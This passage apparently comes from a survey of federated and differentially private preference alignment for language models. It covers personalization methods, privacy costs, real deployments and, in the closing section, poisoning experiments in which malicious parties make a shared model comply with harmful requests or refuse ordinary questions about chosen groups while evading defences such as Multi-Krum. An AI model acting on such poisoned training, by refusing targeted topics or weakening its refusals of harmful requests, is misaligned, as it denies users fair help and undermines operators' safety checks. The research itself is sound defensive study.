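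An encoder compares the model's internal representations of a party's preferred and rejected answers, then estimates a mean and a variance for z. The parties jointly train this encoder and a selector, which is like the one in FedBis but also takes z as an input. The server then uses the selector to tune one language model that takes z as an input too, so the model can answer different parties differently.

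#### Why the code can become useless

Training fits the model to the party's labels while keeping the distribution of its code z close to a default distribution, called the prior. A party with little data may reduce its total loss by copying the prior. If all the parties do this, their codes carry no information about their preferences, a failure called posterior collapse.

For example, suppose z is a single number, the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If a party moves its mean to 2 and keeps the same variance, the penalty is 2²/2 = 2. If the move lowers the prediction loss by 0.1 per pair, a party with ten pairs reduces its total prediction loss by only 1, so it does better by staying at 0. A party with 100 pairs reduces its total prediction loss by 10, so it does better by moving.

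Koo and colleagues replace the fixed prior with a mixture of the distributions that other parties reported in the previous round. Each party learns its own mixture weights using Gumbel-softmax, which makes a nearly all-or-nothing choice trainable by gradient descent. In the example, if a like-minded party is already at 2 and gets all the weight, moving to 2 carries no penalty.

They also add a loss that separates the codes. The server sorts the parties' average codes into two equal-sized clusters and assigns each cluster a prototype, a point in the space of codes. Training penalizes the squared distance between each party's code and its cluster's prototype, and another penalty keeps the prototypes at right angles to each other.

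The selector's formula adds an amount to the scores for "A" and "B" that depends on z but not on what the two answers contain. A fixed z could therefore make a party favour whichever answer comes first, but it could not make one party prefer helpful answers and another cautious ones. The language model receives z through its word embeddings, which would avoid this limitation, and the selector's source code may do the same.

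#### Results with helpfulness and harmlessness

To simulate disagreement, Koo and colleagues gave half the parties only helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and the other half only harmlessness pairs. An OpenAI model then compared each tuned model's answers with the untuned model's, and the table gives the win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness. FedVPL is a simpler version with the fixed prior and no separating loss.

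| Model and number of parties | FedBiscuit | FedVPL | FedVPA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B, 10 parties | 48.9% / 75.1% | 62.2% / 84.6% | 66.5% / 89.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, 100 parties | 42.3% / 69.4% | 53.1% / 77.3% | 55.2% / 82.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 10 parties | 51.7% / 82.5% | 66.8% / 89.2% | 73.2% / 96.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 100 parties | 43.4% / 76.1% | 53.3% / 80.4% | 60.2% / 92.5% |

FedVPA-GP had the highest win rates throughout, and it kept a large lead over FedBiscuit when one side made up 80% of the parties. Its lead over FedVPL was sometimes small, such as 2 points on helpfulness with Qwen and 100 parties, which is about the size of the reported error.

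In FedVPL's own results, it beat FedBiscuit by 13 points on helpfulness with Qwen and ten parties. This is puzzling because Koo and colleagues report that FedVPL's codes collapsed, which should have made it perform about as well as a shared selector. Either the collapse was partial or much of the gain came from something other than personalization.

The evaluation was also coarse. Each win rate came from at most 30 answers, so chance could move it by about 9 points. Under the published prompt, the judge decides which answer is "more helpful and harmless", which combines the two qualities that the table reports separately. The simulated conflict was fairly mild, because one model can often satisfy both halves by helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones.

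### Removing group bias from a shared starting point

Parties can also train one shared reward model and then each tune a full copy on their own pairs. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that this can work very well even when parties give opposite labels to the same answers, which means the shared model cannot match everyone's labels.

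One simulation had 40 parties in four groups of ten. Each group preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. After 200 rounds of federated averaging, the shared reward model was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Each party then tuned its own copy for ten steps, and the copies' average accuracy rose to 93.5%. Models trained centrally for each true group reached 91.5% after the same tuning.

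Kim and colleagues suggest that the parties disagree about which answer is better but agree about what distinguishes the answers. Suppose the reward for an elementary answer is w, and a PhD-level answer gets 0. Parties that like elementary answers train w to 4, and the others train it to −4. If the two sides are equal in size, w averages to 0. But both sides needed the model to recognize an elementary answer, so averaging preserves that ability, and each party only has to learn the sign of w.

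Group bias appears when one side is larger. If 30 of the 40 parties prefer elementary answers, w averages 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the minority has to undo the majority's preference before it can learn its own. In the experiment with this split, when the shared model made a mistake, it gave the wrong answer a reward 27 higher on average than the right one, compared with 2.3 higher when the groups were equal. Ten local steps corrected only 2% of these mistakes, compared with 92% in the balanced case.

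#### How FedGD balances the groups

Kim and colleagues remove the bias with a method called FedGD:

1. The server keeps several temporary models and regroups the parties every 20 rounds, as in FedBiscuit, but lets the groups differ in size.
2. Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups, discards these models and starts a new reward model.
3. In each later round, the server draws parties evenly from the groups. It averages their updates within each group, then gives every group equal weight.
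4. Each party tunes its own copy of the finished model.

A group with five of the 40 parties therefore gets a quarter of the influence instead of an eighth. Each of its members has three times the influence of a member of a 15-party group. That would be contentious if everyone had to use the shared model, but here the shared model is only a starting point for the parties' own models.

The table shows accuracy before and after local tuning, with 400 rounds of federated training. FedGD used half of those rounds to find the groups. The uneven groups had 15, 15, 5 and 5 parties. The last column covers 34 real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

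| Starting model | Equal groups: before / 10 steps / 80 steps | Uneven groups: before / 10 steps / 80 steps | Real annotators: before / 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each party trains alone) | 49.2% / 50.0% / 58.1% | 50.3% / 51.3% / 58.7% | 51.2% / 54.6% |
| Trained on pooled pairs | 51.8% / 53.7% / 55.4% | 56.0% / 56.9% / 62.6% | 58.1% / 61.0% |
| FedBiscuit's selectors | 68.8% / 66.9% / 71.5% | 78.5% / 77.9% / 80.8% | 59.1% / 57.1% |
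| Federated averaging | 50.4% / 92.5% / 94.7% | 55.6% / 90.6% / 93.8% | 60.8% / 63.0% |
| FedGD | 49.2% / 94.6% / 94.3% | 55.0% / 92.4% / 93.8% | 60.6% / 64.4% |

FedGD's main advantage over plain averaging is speed. With uneven groups, it led by about 2 points after ten local steps, but the two were level after 80. Longer shared training also made uneven groups less of a problem. With only 200 rounds of shared training, plain averaging on uneven groups reached 61.8% after ten local steps, while balanced sampling reached 92.4%.

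Training on the pooled pairs did surprisingly badly. Pooled training mixes conflicting labels in every batch, while each federated party takes 30 steps on its own labels before the server averages the results. The federated advantage grew with the number of local steps and largely disappeared when Kim and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth. So although local steps can distort the final shared model, they may make it a better starting point for each party's own model.

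The same lead researcher, Kim (2026), also found in the dissertation *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* that one shared starting model can beat several if the parties can tune it for long enough.

The real annotators gained much less than the simulated parties. With Gemma-2B, the ordinary federated model was right 71.3% of the time without personalization, and FedGD reached 72.4% after local tuning. The test covered 50 pairs per annotator, or 1,700 altogether, so the difference is about 18 pairs. Kim and colleagues used a single random seed, and chance could explain the gap. As in the FedBis summary test, the annotators may also have disagreed too little for personalization to matter much.

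### Too little data, or none

Training together helped these annotators more clearly than personalizing their models did. With Gemma-2B, models trained on one annotator's data alone reached 67.7%, about 4 points below the ordinary federated model. The 34 annotators supplied more than 4,000 judgements each on average, and the simulated parties had about 1,200 training pairs each. A typical chatbot user will supply far fewer, which makes it hard to train a private adapter or output layer with thousands or millions of parameters.

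Choosing among a few existing models takes much less data. In the example of groups A and B, 540 of the 544 people who prefer X are in A, so someone who picks X belongs to A with 99% probability. Someone who picks Y belongs to B with 87% probability. A single comparison is often enough to choose between the two models, although real groups would rarely be this distinct.

Koo and colleagues trained on ten parties, then inferred codes for ten new ones without retraining. FedVPA-GP's win rates fell slightly, from 65.3% to 63.2% on helpfulness and from 94.3% to 91.2% on harmlessness. FedVPL's helpfulness win rate fell from 56.2% to 49.3%, close to FedBiscuit's 47.6%. But the encoder inferred these codes from preference pairs that the new parties already had.

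A newcomer needs a default model. FedGD's shared model is a poor choice because it is designed to give nearly even odds on questions that divide the parties. pFedDPO's base is untested without an adapter, since every party trained it with one attached. An operator could keep an ordinary shared model for newcomers or ask them to compare a few answers when they join.

### What the personal part reveals

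Anyone who knows that a person uses group B's model can infer with 99% confidence that they prefer Y. Group membership is therefore sensitive, because of the same link between groups and preferences that makes newcomers easy to place.

FedVPA-GP sends each party's average code and its variance to the server, which passes them to other parties as part of the mixture prior. The message is only 256 bytes, but the separating loss is designed to make it show which side a party is on. FedGD reveals less detail but still shows the server which parties belong together. Secure aggregation would hide the individual messages, so neither server could form groups this way.

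pFedDPO and FedPDPO keep their personal parts at the party, which protects them better. However, Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that pFedDPO's full base updates may leak more than small adapters would. The protection also depends on where the model runs. If it is too large for a phone, the user may have to upload the private adapter to the company that runs it, and that company could then question the personalized model about the user's opinions.

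### Agreement with the user and a common safety floor

A personal model may learn to repeat what its owner already believes, because people may prefer an answer that flatters them or confirms a mistake. Averaging across many parties dilutes an unusual bias, but a private adapter can preserve it. Koo and colleagues mention the risk of such filter bubbles, but none of these experiments tested whether personalized models became less accurate or more flattering.

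Limiting personalization to things like tone, length and reading level would reduce this risk. A patient can reasonably choose a simpler explanation of a drug's side effects, but the list of serious side effects should stay the same. The responses in a preference pair often differ in both style and factual content, so the operator would have to choose the training pairs carefully or check the facts separately.

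Safety is harder to maintain when the server cannot see the personal parts of each model. Jiang and Sarkar warn that private adapters could encode harmful preferences that averaging would have moderated, and they suggest monitoring or regular audits. But an auditor who inspects an adapter may learn its owner's views. A party could instead run a standard set of dangerous requests on its own model and report only how many the model refused, but the server would have to trust the report.

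FedVPA-GP can switch between helpful and harmless modes, which Koo and colleagues present as a strength. But a party with only helpfulness pairs could end up with a code that weakens refusals, so harmlessness should not be treated as just another preference. An operator can avoid this problem by running one shared safety check on every answer, whatever the user's code or adapter. This works only while the operator runs the model, because a party that holds all the weights can remove the check.

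### Where one shared model is still needed

Some questions need the same answer for everyone. Two people with the same income should get the same answer about whether they qualify for a state benefit, even if their views on welfare differ. A public health agency can adjust how it explains a vaccination schedule, but it can't give each community a different schedule to suit its preferences. The same applies to a chatbot that explains a court's filing rules or a company's refund policy.

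A group also needs one result when its members have to act together, such as when a council uses a model to draft a policy statement. Each member can generate a favourite draft, which helps them see where they disagree, but they still have to combine the drafts or choose one.

Personal models also leave conflicts within a party unresolved. A hospital's surgeons, nurses and patients may want different answers from its adapter, and unless each group gets a separate model, the hospital still has to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

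## Adding formal privacy and counting its cost

Personalized models, shared models, and the messages that parties send during training can all reveal people's views. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware hide individual messages from the server operator. Differential privacy adds enough noise to the results that they reveal little about any one person. This noise also makes preferences harder to learn, and it affects some groups more than others.

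### What leaks when the raw data stay put

The server can sometimes reconstruct preference pairs from a party's adapter update, and it can recover a party's forecast for a survey question from a few scores. An operator who requested these scores for hundreds of questions could learn a group's views on politics and religion without seeing any survey forms.

The finished model can also leak information about its training data. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which preference pairs a model had trained on. Against three models tuned with ordinary DPO, the attack ranked a real training pair above a pair the model had never seen 65% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing that a pair was in the training set can itself be harmful, for example if all the pairs came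 from patients of one clinic.

A model can also reveal what a whole group thinks. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a language model on regions' average answers to the World Values Survey. An attacker with the model's parameters could often work out which region a given record came from. Protecting individuals does not prevent this, because a model can learn a region's typical view even if no single person's answer affects the model much.

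### Hiding individual messages from the operator

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the parties' updates without seeing any of them. Suppose three parties want to send 3, 5 and −2. Each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Parties 1 and 2 agree on 40, parties 1 and 3 on 17, and parties 2 and 3 on 25. The messages are then:

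- Party 1: 3 + 40 + 17 = 60
- Party 2: 5 − 40 + 25 = −10
- Party 3: −2 − 17 − 25 = −44

Each message looks random on its own, but the secret numbers cancel when the messages are added, leaving 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. Real protocols use much larger numbers and include a way to finish the sum when a phone drops out.

Secure aggregation leaves the total visible. If three hospitals take part and one sees the total, it can subtract its own update and learn the sum of the other two. Secure aggregation also hides malicious updates and the separate scores that some combining rules need.

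Trusted hardware avoids some of these limits. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and lets outsiders verify which program it is running. Parties encrypt their data so that only an approved program inside the sealed area can decrypt them. That program could calculate a median or prioritize the worst-served group, then release only the combined result. But the data leave each party, which has to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the program.

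### What epsilon promises

Neither tool limits what people can infer from the finished model, which is the purpose of differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one entry. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

When ε is small, changing one entry barely affects the probability of any result. The second number, δ, allows for a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.

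Suppose an attacker starts by thinking that a person is equally likely to have preferred X or Y. With δ = 0, after seeing the result, the attacker can be at most 52% sure which one the person preferred when epsilon is 0.1, 73% sure when it is 1, and 99.9% sure when it is 7. These are worst cases, and a real attacker will usually learn less.

#### What counts as one entry

Label privacy protects only the annotator's choice between two answers and treats the prompt and answers as public. This suits annotators who compare texts that a developer has prepared. Full-record privacy also protects the prompt and answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Label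 privacy would hide the engineer's opinion of the reply but would not protect the question.

An entry can also be one judgement or everything a person contributes. If each judgement has an epsilon of 1, the total for someone who gives ten judgements is up to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. Qi and colleagues note that protecting all of a survey respondent's answers this way multiplies epsilon by the number of questions.

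For phones, the natural choice is to protect all the data on one device as a unit. The same approach fails with five hospitals, because hiding whether one hospital took part would require noise about as large as a fifth of all the data. A hospital would do better to protect each patient or staff member individually and add the noise before it sends anything.

#### Who adds the noise

In the local model of differential privacy, people add noise to their own data, so they do not have to trust the server. In the central model, a trusted server works with the true data and adds noise to the result.

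The central model needs far less noise than the local model. In the example of groups A and B, 544 of 1,000 people prefer X to Y. Changing one person's label changes this count by only 1, so at an epsilon of 1 the server can publish the count with noise of about 1.4 votes, or 0.14 percentage points. If all 1,000 people add noise to their own labels, the errors partly cancel, but the estimated share is still typically off by about 3 percentage points.

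### One label under randomized response

People usually add noise to their own labels with randomized response, which dates from a 1965 survey method. A person's device reports the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the true label 73% of the time.

If 54.4% of people prefer X, the expected share of reports for X is

0.731 × 54.4% + 0.269 × 45.6% ≈ 52.0%

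Because the rate at which devices flip labels is known, the server can reverse the calculation: (0.520 − 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 0.544. But dividing by 0.462 makes every random error about 2.2 times larger, so the server needs about 4.7 times as many labels (1/0.462²) to match the precision of true labels. At an epsilon of 0.1, devices send the true label only 52.5% of the time, and the server needs about 400 times as many labels.

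With 1,000 people and an epsilon of 1, the noise would make Y look more popular than X about 7% of the time. At an epsilon of 0.1, this would happen about 44% of the time, which is close to chance. A trusted server that added its own noise at an epsilon of 0.1 would pick the wrong winner less than 1% of the time.

Asking each person more questions makes the problem worse if the person's total epsilon is fixed. With a total epsilon of 1, a single label is worth about 0.21 of a true label, while ten labels at an epsilon of 0.1 each are together worth only about 0.025. Repeated questions could show whether the members of group B feel strongly about Y, but local privacy adds so much noise that getting useful answers would take far more people.

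### How the cost shrinks with more data

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out the corresponding costs for a reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features and that only the labels are private. Without privacy, the error in the learned weights is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of labels. Local noise adds an error proportional to

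[1 / (e^ε − 1)] × √(d/n)

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Central noise adds only about 1/(εn), multiplied by a factor that depends on d. With 100 times as many labels, the local cost falls to a tenth and the central cost to a hundredth. On a large dataset, the central cost becomes negligible next to the ordinary error, whereas the local cost remains the same fraction of it.

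The finished language model follows the same pattern. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) find in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that with local noise, n labels are only as useful as n × [(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)]² labels without noise, and the loss in quality grows accordingly. Cho and Sun prove that with central noise, the part of the loss due to privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

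#### Correcting for the flipped labels

A reward model needs the same kind of correction as the simple count. At an epsilon of 1, the loss can count each reported label as 1.58 labels for the reported answer and −0.58 labels for the other, so that the flips cancel on average. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that corrects for the flips at any epsilon. Their guarantee for a more obvious method, which builds the chance of a flip into the model's predictions, holds only when epsilon is above a threshold that depends on the size of the rewards.

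Without a correction, noise can change which answer wins. At an epsilon of 1, the reported share for X falls from 90% to 68% in group A and rises from 1% to 27% in group B. Group A's reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.78, and group B's from 4.60 to 0.98. The size-weighted average of the gaps was 0.52 in favour of Y, and it becomes

0.6 × 0.78 − 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.08

in favour of X. Nobody's preference has changed, but the noise has removed most of the extra weight that group B got from being nearly unanimous.

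### What experiments have measured

#### Noise on the labels

Wu, Thareja and colleagues tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on 38,821 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, applying randomized response to the labels. The model's win rate was 0.538 before preference training and 0.704 after DPO without privacy. With randomized response, it was 0.530 at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.554 at 0.5 and 0.607 at 2.

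The formula predicts the result at an epsilon of 0.1, where all 38,821 labels are worth only about 97 true ones. At an epsilon of 2 they are worth about 22,500, which should be plenty, yet the model improved less than half as much as DPO did. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the method, which deliberately underestimates uncertain rewards and uses PPO instead of DPO. Wu, Thareja and colleagues did not report running the same method with true labels, so the gap between 0.607 and 0.704 cannot be attributed to privacy alone.

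Qi and colleagues used survey questions to compare adding noise to labels with adding noise to gradients. In one test, they scored how closely a model's answers matched each country's published distribution, with 1 as a perfect match. The untuned model scored 0.686, and the model tuned without privacy scored 0.843. Randomized response, which adds noise to labels, scored 0.748 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.836 at 5, while noisy gradients scored only about 0.70.

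In Qi and colleagues' main test, randomized response approached the non-private result only at an epsilon of around 10. At an epsilon above 9, this method changes fewer than one label in 2,000, so it offers hardly any protection. Qi and colleagues also reworded each survey question 20 times and gave every version the same answer before adding noise. If they added noise to each copy separately, as their formula implies, the total epsilon for one answer is up to 20 times the stated figure, which makes the privacy guarantee weaker than reported.

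#### Noise on reward learning only

To protect full records, developers usually add noise to gradients. For each training example, they calculate how it would change the model, shrink that change if it exceeds a fixed limit (called clipping), and then add noise in proportion to the limit. A lower limit allows less noise but distorts the changes from more examples.

Cho and Sun argue that this works badly for DPO. Its gradients have no upper limit because they involve dividing by the probability of an answer, which can be close to zero. Cho and Sun therefore apply the noise only to a reward model with a frozen network and one trainable final layer. This model's gradients have a known maximum, so the clipping limit can be high enough that clipping rarely matters. A public language model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the private reward model picks one. This step uses no private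 data, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, an epsilon of 1 and a strong penalty for departing from the reference model (β = 2), the method achieved a little over half of the possible improvement, while private DPO left the model 4.8 times as far from the optimum as it had been before training. With β = 1, the two methods did about equally well. With β = 0.5 and only 100 pairs, private DPO did better.

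On 8,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, Cho and Sun's reward model identified the preferred answer 58.9% of the time at an epsilon of 0.5 and 59.7% at 2. Cho and Sun attribute the small difference to the limits of the frozen network. The private versions of DPO and RLHF reached 52% to 53%. However, the test scored those two by the total probability that the language model gave each answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers. The paper gives no non-private result for this test.

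The reward model can only choose among answers the public model writes. When a user asked for a chief executive's phone number, the system returned an invented number when choosing from two or four answers, and a refusal when choosing from eight or more.

#### Noise at every stage of a medical chatbot

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) added noise to every stage of training a medical chatbot with 8 billion parameters: supervised tuning on conversations between doctors and patients, the reward model, and PPO. Each preference pair set the doctor's real reply against one from a language model imitating a non-expert, so nobody had to compare answers by hand.

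On 500 biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, non-private training raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. The private models scored 54% to 55% at every epsilon from 1 to 7, so training did not improve their accuracy on this test. They answered "yes" almost every time, as the untuned model did. The untuned model was right on every question whose answer was yes and on fewer than 1% of those whose answer was no. Non-private training raised accuracy on the "no" questions to over 50%. Bhujel describes the private models' bias towards "yes" as a side effect of the noise, but the noise seems instead to have stopped training from correcting a bias the model already had.

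The private chatbot did better on other measures. Three AI judges gave it an overall score of 2.86 at an epsilon of 7, compared with 2.40 for a non-private model with only supervised tuning. They did not score a non-private RLHF model, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of RLHF from the quality lost to noise.

Attacks meant to identify training records succeeded only slightly more often than guessing, even against the non-private models. The test therefore could not show whether the noise helped in practice, though only the private models have a guarantee against other attacks.

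#### Synthetic preference pairs

Gao and Yang use the private data to label new, artificial preference pairs:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. The method subtracts the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one.
2. With noise at each step, it compresses these differences to 20 numbers, sorts them into five clusters and trains a simple reward model on each cluster.
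3. A language model writes five answers to each of many public prompts.
4. For each prompt, the method draws a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely to come up. That cluster's reward model chooses the best and worst answers, which become a new pair.

Developers can use the artificial pairs as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee. The random draw also represents minorities better than FedBiscuit's majority vote, because a cluster with 40% of the private pairs labels about 40% of the artificial ones. The method needs all the private pairs in one place, but a large hospital could run it on its own records and share only the artificial pairs.

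On HH-RLHF, a model tuned on artificial pairs with an epsilon of 2 had a win rate of 56.5%. Training on the real pairs gave 37.0% with the same epsilon and 38.7% without noise. Privacy cannot explain why the artificial pairs did better than non-private training on real ones, so they must have had some other advantage, most likely better-written answers. The next table gives win rates on another dataset, OpenAssistant, and shows how much they depend on the model that writes those answers. Epsilon is 4 wherever there is noise.

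| Tuned model | Real pairs, no noise | Real pairs, noise | Artificial pairs, answers by Llama-3-8B | Artificial pairs, answers by Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 59.4% | 54.9% | 51.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.9% | 30.1% | 36.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.1% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |

When Llama generated the answers, the artificial pairs did worse than noisy training on real pairs for two of the three models. Gao and Yang report that their method still outperformed the others in separate tests where every method used the same prompts or the same model to generate answers.

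This experiment also gives the clearest measure of how much noise hurts performance, because it includes the same training with and without noise. Noise lowered the win rate by 4 to 13 points on real pairs. The drop was less than 2 points with artificial pairs, probably because the noise affected only a few small reward models.

Noise gave limited protection against the attack on training pairs. For models tuned on real pairs, noise at an epsilon of 4 lowered the attack's success from 65–74% to 62–70%. For models tuned on artificial pairs, the attack did no better than chance, with or without noise. Those models had never seen the real text, which seems to have protected it from this attack more than the noise did.

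### Who pays for the noise

Noise distorts estimates more for small groups than for large ones. With randomized response at an epsilon of 1, the estimated share of people who prefer X is typically off by about 1 percentage point in a group of 10,000 and by almost 10 points in a group of 100. For group B, with 400 members, the error is about 5 points. Since only 1% of the group prefers X, the estimate would be zero or below about four times in ten, and it would not show whether the group was unanimous or only close to it.

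Central noise is much smaller, but it has the same absolute size for every group. Noise of 1.4 votes is trivial in a group of 10,000 but amounts to 7 percentage points in a group of 20.

Clipping can hurt a minority even without noise. In the one-parameter model of groups A and B, each label for X pulls the reward gap θ up by 1 − σ(θ), and each label for Y pulls it down by σ(θ). Without clipping, the pulls balance at the true share for X, 54.4%. If training limits each pull to 0.3, they balance when

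0.544 × (1 − σ(θ)) = 0.456 × 0.3

which gives σ(θ) ≈ 0.75. The model now predicts that 75% of people prefer X. Labels that contradict the model produce the largest pulls, so clipping weakens the side that is already losing.

Some methods exclude small groups by design. Gao and Yang's proof of privacy requires every cluster to have a minimum size, so they discard any cluster with less than 1/(K + 4) of the data, where K is the number of clusters. With five clusters, the cutoff is one ninth, or about 1,570 of the 14,167 pairs in OpenAssistant. A distinctive preference shared by 10% of people could therefore be discarded before the method creates any artificial pairs.

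The cutoff is a stated rule of the method, but the effects of noise and clipping on groups A and B come from calculations for very simple models. The experimental results are mainly averages over all the test data, which do not show whether small groups lost more than large ones. Researchers could easily measure this by training the same model with and without noise and comparing the change in each group's score.

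### What runs on real devices

#### Google's keyboard

The largest deployments of private federated learning help people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 small language models that predict the next word or rank suggestions in Google's Gboard keyboard. Each phone trains on its own user's typing and clips its update. The server averages at least 6,500 updates in a round and adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers everything a device contributes over the whole training run.

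The privacy levels are weaker than those in many experiments. Xu and colleagues use a different scale, but the reported values convert to an epsilon of roughly 4.5 to 15.6 when δ is one in ten billion. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower.

A strong privacy guarantee is easier to combine with good accuracy when the population of devices is large. In tests on several languages, averaging updates from 6,500 phones with 13 times as much noise gave about the same accuracy as averaging updates from 500. The languages had between about 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices each. With 1 million devices and 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, some phones would have to take part about 20 times, and each time weakens the guarantee. With 16.6 million, no phone would need to take part more than twice. For a language with fewer users, the developers may have to accept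 a weaker guarantee or a less accurate model.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee by July 2025. The system still relies on a trusted server to add the noise. Because large language models strain phones and networks, Google trains small models privately and uses them to select artificial text for training the larger ones.

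#### Sealed processors and noisy polls

In October 2025, Google began using trusted hardware to study how people use its Recorder app. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that phones encrypt and upload some transcripts if their owners have opted in. A language model inside a sealed area of a processor sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only noisy totals, with an epsilon of 1 per user in the published example. Outsiders can inspect the code and check that the processor runs it. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current versions of such hardware have known weaknesses.

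In April 2025, Apple described a system that learns from users' emails while leaving the text on their devices. The system writes many artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to devices whose owners have opted in. Each device compares these with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which ones are chosen most often overall and uses them to train or test features such as email summaries. It uses a similar poll to find common requests for custom emoji, with enough noise that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

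These systems learn typing patterns and usage trends, not which of two answers about religion or abortion people prefer, and they do not have to settle disagreements between groups. A threshold of hundreds of users works well for finding popular emoji requests, but it would hide the views of a community of 50 people.

### Whether local storage satisfies the law

The Spanish authority explains in its guidance that data protection law covers training even when the data stays on a device or in a hospital, so the organizations involved still need a legal ground for that training.

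Adding noise does not automatically change this. The GDPR does not set an epsilon below which data become anonymous, and Bhujel explicitly does not claim that PrivMedChat's guarantee proves compliance. A label that is true with 73% probability and stored under a user's name still carries information about that user, so it is probably still personal data. A noisy total over thousands of people is much more likely to count as anonymous.

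## Resisting a minority of malicious parties

Encryption and noise protect honest parties from a curious server operator, but the operator also needs protection from dishonest parties. It never sees the data behind an update, so it has to trust that each party trained on real preferences. A party poisons the shared model when it sends false labels, scores or updates in order to change what the model learns.

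### What an attacker controls

A single false label does limited harm because it can only mark the wrong answer as preferred. But a small share of false labels can still reverse a narrow majority. In the example of groups A and B, 544 of the 1,000 people prefer X. An attacker who switched 45 of those people's labels to Y would give Y a majority of 501 to 499. With β = 0.1, the tuned model's chance of giving X would fall from 85% to 49%.

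Scores can do more harm than labels unless the server limits their range. Rules that favour the worst-served party are particularly vulnerable to false scores. Updates give an attacker the most freedom, because an adapter contains millions of numbers and each can have any size.

Some attackers want the whole model to fail, which the operator would soon notice. An attacker who changes the model's answers on only one subject is harder to detect. Each party has less influence on the shared model when more parties take part. One of ten hospitals has about a tenth of the influence, while one of the 6,500 phones in a Gboard training round has about 0.015%. A party can also poison the model without knowing it, for example if a clinic buys its labels from a dishonest contractor.

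### What the attack experiments found

The federated experiments so far concern instruction tuning, in which parties train on example answers rather than comparisons between answers. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) used the OpenFedLLM code to train a 7-billion-parameter model with ten parties. Three of the ten tried to make the shared model comply with harmful requests. An automated judge rated 66% of the model's answers to such requests as safe when every party was honest, and 26% when three were malicious. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness hardly changed. In a second experiment, which used different training data for both the honest and the malicious parties, the share of safe answers fell from 43% to 6%.

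Six existing defences did little to help, leaving the share of safe answers between 24% and 28% in the first case. The paper's abstract gives their best improvement as 4 percentage points, but its tables show gains of up to 15 points on a simpler measure that matches phrases in the answers. Even with that gain, the model was far less safe than one trained by honest parties.

Ye and colleagues had more success repairing the finished model. The server trained it briefly on 1,000 examples, a mix of helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. When a separate language model wrote the examples, the share of safe answers rose from 26% to 84%. When the damaged model wrote its own, the share rose to 73%, but helpfulness fell from 4.14 to 3.73. The 84% is well above the 66% reached with only honest parties, so part of the gain comes from safety training that the model would have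 lacked even without an attack.

Such a repair works only for harms that the operator thinks of. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested attacks in which malicious parties made the model refuse ordinary questions about a chosen subject, such as men, lawyers or the US Democratic Party. When a tenth of the parties were malicious, the shared model refused 59% to 66% of the targeted questions, depending on the type of attack. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other subjects, so a general test would show little wrong.

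With two malicious parties out of ten, the model refused 95% to 98% of questions about the Democratic Party. It still refused 92% to 96% under Multi-Krum, a widely used defence, and at least 91% under three other defences. The same defences stopped older attacks that rely on a hidden trigger phrase. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that a model that can already refuse needs only a small change to learn a new refusal. The malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates were, so a defence that removes unusual updates could remove an honest party's update first.

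Poisoned data can do serious harm. In a test on pooled data, poisoning 1% of the examples made a medical chatbot refuse 23% of questions from patients of one ethnicity, even after further training on doctor-patient conversations.

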